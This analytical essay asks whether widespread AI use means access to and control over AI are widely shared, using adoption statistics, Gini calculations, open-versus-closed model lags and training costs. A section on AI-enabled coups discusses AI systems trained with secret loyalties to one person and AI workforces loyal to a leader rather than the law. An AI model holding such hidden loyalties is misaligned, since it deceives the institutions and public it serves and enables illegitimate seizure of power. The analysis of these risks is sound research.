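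## Does wide use mean that access and control are widely shared?

Another argument from wide use is that power over AI must be dispersed, because everyone already has AI and nobody can dominate a technology that everyone has. If that is right, there is little reason to fear that a few companies or governments will dominate it.

"In everyone's hands" could refer to use of some AI, access to the strongest systems, or control over how developers train and release them. AI can be widely used without access or control being widely shared. Every household in a town may drink water from the same reservoir while one company decides how to treat the water and what to charge. The company has power partly because everyone depends on it, so wide use can strengthen concentrated control.

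Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduces separate indexes for where AI breakthroughs happen, where the capacity to scale them exists, and where people use AI. A country could rank high on use and low on the other two.

### Ten people and their Gini coefficients

Suppose ten people all have predictive text on their phones, four of them use a chatbot, and one has a frontier agent. All ten "use AI", but they have access to quite different tools.

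The Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for incomes, measures how unequal the shares are. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person in a large group has everything. To calculate it, line people up from the smallest share to the largest and plot how much of the total they hold between them as you move along the line. If everyone has the same, the plot is a straight diagonal with an area of 1/2 under it. If only a fraction p of the people hold the thing, in equal amounts, the plot stays at zero until it reaches the first holder and then climbs straight to 1. The area under it is a triangle of size p/2. The Gini coefficient is the part of the diagonal's area that has gone missing:

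Gini = (1/2 − p/2) ÷ 1/2 = 1 − p

This gives 1 − 1 = 0 for predictive text, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the chatbot, and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the agent. Of the three, the claim that AI is in everyone's hands is true only of predictive text.

The formula applies only when all holders have equal shares, which is rarely true. If one of the four chatbot users spends seven hours a week on it and the others spend one hour each, the coefficient for hours of use is 0.78 instead of 0.6.

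None of the ten has control. The agent's owner can tell it what to do, but a company outside the group decided how to train it and could withdraw it at any time. If 100 people shared those decisions equally for the whole world, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.99999999. If 100,000 people did, it would still be about 0.99999. The coefficient hardly distinguishes a small clique from a large institution, so it is a poor guide to control. Counting the people who decide and asking who could overrule them is more informative.

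### Use is spreading, but unevenly

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, up from 15.1% in the first half of 2025, according to Microsoft figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). If every user counts equally, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.85 to 0.81, so use is becoming less concentrated.

AI adoption differs greatly between countries. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, while Thailand is at 13.4%. South Korea reached 40.6%, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. The United States ranks only 21st, with 33.0%, although it is home to several of the leading developers.

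Microsoft describes a widening gap in AI use between the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and the Global South. The gap did widen in percentage points, from 9.8 in early 2025 (22.9% against 13.1%) to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026 (28.8% against 16.2%). But the ratio between the two rates barely changed, with the North's rate going from about 1.75 times the South's to about 1.78 times. The figures also imply that about two thirds of the world's users live in the Global South, because most people live there.

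Much of the gap in AI use between the North and the South seems to come from factors other than AI, such as internet access. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. In that quarter, 27.5% of people in the North used AI, compared with 15.4% in the South, which makes the North's rate 79% higher. Among people with internet access, the North's rate was only about 30% higher. This calculation is rough because the figures may cover different age groups, but it suggests that expanding internet access would increase AI use in the South more than improving chatbots would.

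These estimates have limits. Microsoft bases them on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for the market shares of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who tried a free chatbot once counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) wrongly describes it as a count of people who use AI daily.

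In January, Anthropic (2026) published a report on how people had used its assistant, Claude, the previous November. The figures cover only Claude, so they partly reflect where it is popular. India accounted for 5.8% of use, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic's brief on India. But India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so its share of Claude use is only about a third of its share of the population. In an earlier edition of the report, the United States accounted for 21.6% of use, with about 4% of the world's people. Use is also concentrated within India. Anthropic warned that heavier and broader use in richer countries could widen global inequality, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*.

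South Korea shows how AI use can spread without giving users control over the technology. Its rate of AI use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025. Microsoft links the rise to OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than earlier models. Millions of Koreans gained a more useful tool because of how an American company trained its model. If OpenAI had given Korean a lower priority, they could have complained or switched to another product, but they could not have changed the training.

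### Who can use the strongest systems?

The public can't always use the strongest model that outsiders have tested. In late October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of model ability, when Google was offering it only to selected users. People who used a public chatbot every day could not buy access to it. The American executive order of June 2026 provides for early government access, which also implies that developers release models in stages.

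Other models stay inside the company that built them, at least for a time. In December 2026 Anthropic published a paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument. Although anyone could read the proof, only people with Anthropic's permission could use the model.

Developers can have good reasons to restrict access. If a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws, giving web browser makers access a few weeks early lets them fix their software before criminals get the same help. But early access would also give the selected users an advantage over everyone else if they wanted to attack.

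#### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Open-weight models do the most to spread access. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. Closed models run only on computers that their developers or the developers' partners control.

Researchers usually express the distance between the two as a lag in time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it like this:

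lag = release date of the open model − date when a closed model first scored at least as high

Open-weight models can lag closed ones by only a few months and still leave their users able to do noticeably less. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

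Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's other estimates, which vary by task. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of the gap in cyber abilities from the UK government's AI institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

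| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |
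| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The rows measure different abilities, so they don't show whether the lag is growing. The difference between public and private benchmarks is more informative, because developers can train on the public questions but not the private ones. If developers of open models train on public questions more, or gain more from doing so, the private figure is the more accurate measure of the lag.

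All of these estimates also leave out models that developers haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, outsiders who use open models are seven months behind the company's own staff.

People can download a model without being able to run it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. That is a million times the size of the network in Google's keyboard and about 44 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Most people would have to rent a server or pay a company to run the model for them. Smaller models are easier to run, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that those small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI performance of a year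 or less before.

Open-weight models can also cost less to use. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. A job that cost $10 with GPT-5.2 would cost about $8.50 with the median model and $1 with the cheapest, if they could do it with the same amount of text. GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, so this is more a comparison of affordable AI than of the frontier.

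Still, these models can do valuable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but in their view nobody used it for economically valuable work. Open models therefore make access much wider, but the strongest systems remain some months out of most people's reach.

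### Who decides how developers train and release them?

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, which keeps the number of developers small. *News You Can Use* (2025) reprints part of an interview in which Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says that the chips needed to develop a frontier system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A rough calculation supports him. A 100-day training run at California's threshold would need roughly 29,000 chips, which would cost $870 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Renting them for the run at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would still cost about $140 million, excluding staff and failed experiments.

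Computing power also matters after training. Suppose a company publishes its best model and a small charity downloads it. The charity can afford to run one copy, while the company runs 100,000. Both have access to the same system, but the company can put 100,000 times as much AI labour into a project. Falling prices help the charity run more copies, but they help the company just as much.

Open weights give users some control over a model. Someone who has downloaded it can retrain it, remove its restrictions or keep using it after the developer has stopped working on it, and the developer cannot take it back. This control is real, but it covers only the user's copy. The developer still decides how to train the next model and whether to publish it. A hospital that built its records system on an open model could keep using that model indefinitely, but it would have no right to an improved version.

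Users of closed models have less say. When OpenAI made GPT-5 choose automatically how long to think, that one product decision changed how ChatGPT answered many of its hundreds of millions of users. Users can switch easily, since most American users of Gemini already use ChatGPT too. The threat of losing them probably pushes companies to keep prices low and quality high, which customers notice, but it has much less effect on what happens during training or who gets a new model first.

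Governments can also influence developers. The EU's and California's rules for the largest models make their developers answerable to people outside the company, but they don't let the public decide what developers build.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

The most detailed warning about concentration comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They point out that even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and that enough refusals can stop a coup. AI that could do this work would remove the need for their cooperation. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen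 even in an established democracy.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarises three risk factors:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, instead of to the law or the institution.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires.

Wider access to the strongest systems would directly reduce only the risk from exclusive access, and it could make secret loyalties more dangerous. Suppose every ministry in a country uses the same AI assistant and has full access to it, but an engineer at its developer has secretly trained it to favour one politician. The engineer would have more power than if only one ministry used the assistant.

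Davidson and colleagues also distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within them. Control could be concentrated within one company even in a seemingly healthy market of five equally strong ones. If the head of that company could direct its most capable systems without anyone else's approval, the other four companies might not find out in time to respond.

People who expect power to disperse can reply that exclusive access is hard to keep. If open models catch up within months, a would-be ruler has only a short time to act before rivals, journalists and other governments have similar systems. This reply is strong while progress is fairly steady. A four-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.26 times as capable as everyone else's if AI's ability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. The length of the lead therefore matters less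 than how fast AI improves during it, and that speed would change most if AI began to automate AI research.

Sharing access widely also has dangers. Semafor notes that open weights let users adapt models and collaborate more easily, but also let them remove the safeguards. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, but they have to protect every user, while an attacker needs only one who hasn't updated. Someone could therefore accept everything Davidson and colleagues say about coups and still think it would be worse for every criminal to have a frontier model.

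For many countries, a share of the benefits may matter more than control. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most from "small AI", affordable systems for particular tasks that they adapt to local languages and needs, rather than from building frontier models. A clinic that needs help reading X-rays may do very well with such a system. This is a good reason to spend a limited budget on such tools, but it doesn't address the worry about coups, because the clinic's system would be far less capable than a frontier model controlled by a hostile government.

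The two sides disagree mainly about systems that don't exist yet, so today's figures can't show which is right. But some kinds of evidence would strengthen one side's case.

| | Would suggest that power is dispersing | Would suggest that it is concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Agents spread to small firms and poorer countries | A few companies and governments do most of the agents' work |
| Access | Open models catch up faster on private benchmarks | Developers keep their best models internal for longer, or stop publishing weights |
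| Control | More organisations can afford to train frontier models, and outsiders can check the training | A few insiders can change a model's goals without anyone else knowing |

Surveys and usage data already cover much of the first row. The other rows depend partly on facts only the developers have, such as how long a company uses a model internally before anyone outside can, and how many people must approve a change to its training.
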